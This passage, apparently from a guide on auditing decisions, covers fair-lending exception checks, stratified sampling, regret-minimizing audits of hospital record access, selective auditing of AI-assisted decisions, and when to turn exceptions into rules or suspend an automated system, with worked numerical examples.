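Auditors can find every exception defensible and still miss that some people get exceptions more often than others. US bank examiners look for such differences because federal law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by race, sex and certain other characteristics. The warning signs listed in the regulators' joint fair-lending procedures, published in 2009, include vague guidance on exceptions and large differences in who receives them.

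A bank might normally refuse a mortgage if debt payments would take more than 43% of the applicant's income, but let loan officers make exceptions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants just over the limit | 200 | 100 |
| Exceptions granted | 60 | 12 |
| Share granted | 30% | 12% |

Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the gap doesn't prove discrimination, because applicants in group A may have had more savings. An examiner therefore compares individual files. She might find that the bank approved a man from group A at 46% because he had a year's payments in savings, but refused a woman from group B at 45% who had saved the same amount. The bank would have to explain the difference. If the loan officer asked the man about his savings but not the woman, the unequal treatment began before the decision.

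This test works only if the bank keeps records of the people who didn't get an exception. A log of only the 72 granted exceptions would show 60 for one group and 12 for the other, but not how many people in each group had needed one. The insurer should likewise record every late request, including those it refused. It should compare patients of different races, and also large hospitals with small clinics, since a hospital with a billing department may simply know which words count as good cause.

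### Choosing what to inspect

Auditors can't re-decide every case, and with a simple random sample they would spend most of their time on routine ones. ACUS suggests *stratified* sampling as one alternative, in which auditors sample some kinds of case more heavily than others. Suppose the insurer has 9,000 routine requests and 1,000 unusual ones, and checks 100 of each. It finds one error among the routine files and 12 among the unusual ones. The estimated overall error rate is (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 12%), or 2.1%. If the insurer didn't weight the groups by their share of all requests, it would divide 13 by 200 and report 6.5%.

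Targeting individual reviewers is riskier. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration singled out judges who were especially inclined to grant benefits. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that lawsuits and political opposition ended the programme.

*Regret Minimizing Audits*, by Blocki, Christin and colleagues, presents a method for auditors who may not know in advance where the problems are, and whose subjects may adapt. In its main example, a hospital has to give staff broad access to patients' records, since blocking a doctor by mistake could harm somebody, so it inspects the access log afterwards. Some employees look up celebrities or relatives out of curiosity. In each round, which might be a day or a quarter, the auditor decides how many accesses of each type to inspect. Inspections cost money, and a violation costs the hospital more if outsiders discover it first.

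The method works as follows:

1. The program gives a weight to every possible way of dividing the inspections, such as 40% on celebrities' records and 60% on everyone else's.
2. In each round it picks one division at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, it estimates from the observed losses how each division would have done.
4. It raises the weights of the divisions that did better than average and lowers the others.

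*Regret* is the difference between the hospital's average loss per round and the average loss under the best fixed division, chosen by someone who knew about every violation. Blocki and colleagues prove that regret is at most about 2√(2 ln N / T), where N is the number of possible divisions and T is the number of rounds. The guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the method and controls all the employees. Considering many more divisions raises the bound only slightly, but it falls slowly over time. A hospital that audits weekly would need four years to halve the bound it had after one year.

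The comparison is also only with the best *fixed* division, which may be poor if the pattern of violations keeps changing. The hospital must estimate how much a scandal would cost. When they wrote *Audit Mechanisms for Privacy Protection in Healthcare Environments*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues had not yet tried the method on real data, which hospitals are reluctant to share for privacy reasons.

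*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that chooses case by case which decisions to review. It sends a decision to an expert whenever the AI's confidence is below a threshold, and spot-checks a small random share of the rest. Suppose an organisation wants at most 10% of the AI's errors to go undetected and spot-checks 5% of the confident decisions. An error found in a spot check probably represents about 20 like it, so the method raises the threshold sharply, by 0.17 with one reasonable setting. An error found among the low-confidence decisions lowers the threshold by only 0.001.

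Over time this keeps the expected share of escaped errors close to the 10% target, however badly calibrated the confidence scores are. With the same setting, the gap between that share and the target is at most 120 divided by the number of errors. After 6,000 errors, the gap is at most two percentage points. An insurer whose software made 1,000 errors a year would have a margin of 12 points after the first year, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee. The proof also assumes that the expert always catches the error, so the insurer would first need to test its physicians on cases with planted errors.

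### Changing the rule or stopping the system

Audit results can show that the policy needs changing, but reviewers usually can't change it. ACUS recommends passing recurring problems to the people who write the rules. The Social Security Administration did this when its quality reviews showed that some persistent errors came from ambiguities in its policy. It then clarified the policy.

A repeated exception is ready to become a rule when reviewers nearly always grant it for the same reason and a program can check that reason. Say the insurer's medical director received 48 late requests from clinics whose computers had failed, and accepted 46. She refused the other two because the clinics had waited more than a week after their systems came back. The insurer could write a rule that accepts any request filed within seven days of the end of a documented outage. It should first test the draft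 on all 48 cases to see whether it would reverse any of her decisions. It should also have someone who hasn't seen her decisions judge a sample of the cases, in case she was too generous. A person would still need to consider requests that were late for other reasons.

The insurer should withdraw a rule when an audit shows that individual review would do better. Suppose a rule automatically refuses scans to patients who have had less than six weeks of physiotherapy, and a blind re-review of 100 random refusals finds that 38 patients needed the scan. If physicians are wrong 5% of the time and a wrongful refusal costs $500, review would save (0.38 − 0.05) × $500, or $165 a case, and would cost $60 a case. A rule that lacks legal authority must be withdrawn whatever its error rate, but quality checks can fail to detect such a rule, as they did in Australia.

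The insurer should decide in advance what would make it stop the whole system, since managers with a backlog may keep putting it off. If it tolerates a 1% error rate and checks 300 random automatic approvals a month, it should expect about three errors. At that rate, eight or more errors would occur by chance in only about 1.2% of months, so eight is a reasonable point at which to suspend automatic approval. Other events should stop the system at once, such as a refusal sent without a physician's decision. The ICO suggests planning a fallback, such as having people check each automated result until the developers have fixed the fault.

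The insurer then has to find the people the fault has already affected. If its records show that the faulty version ran from 3 June to 19 August, it can decide every request from those weeks again. Without the version numbers, it would have to reopen the whole year's requests or wait for patients to complain.
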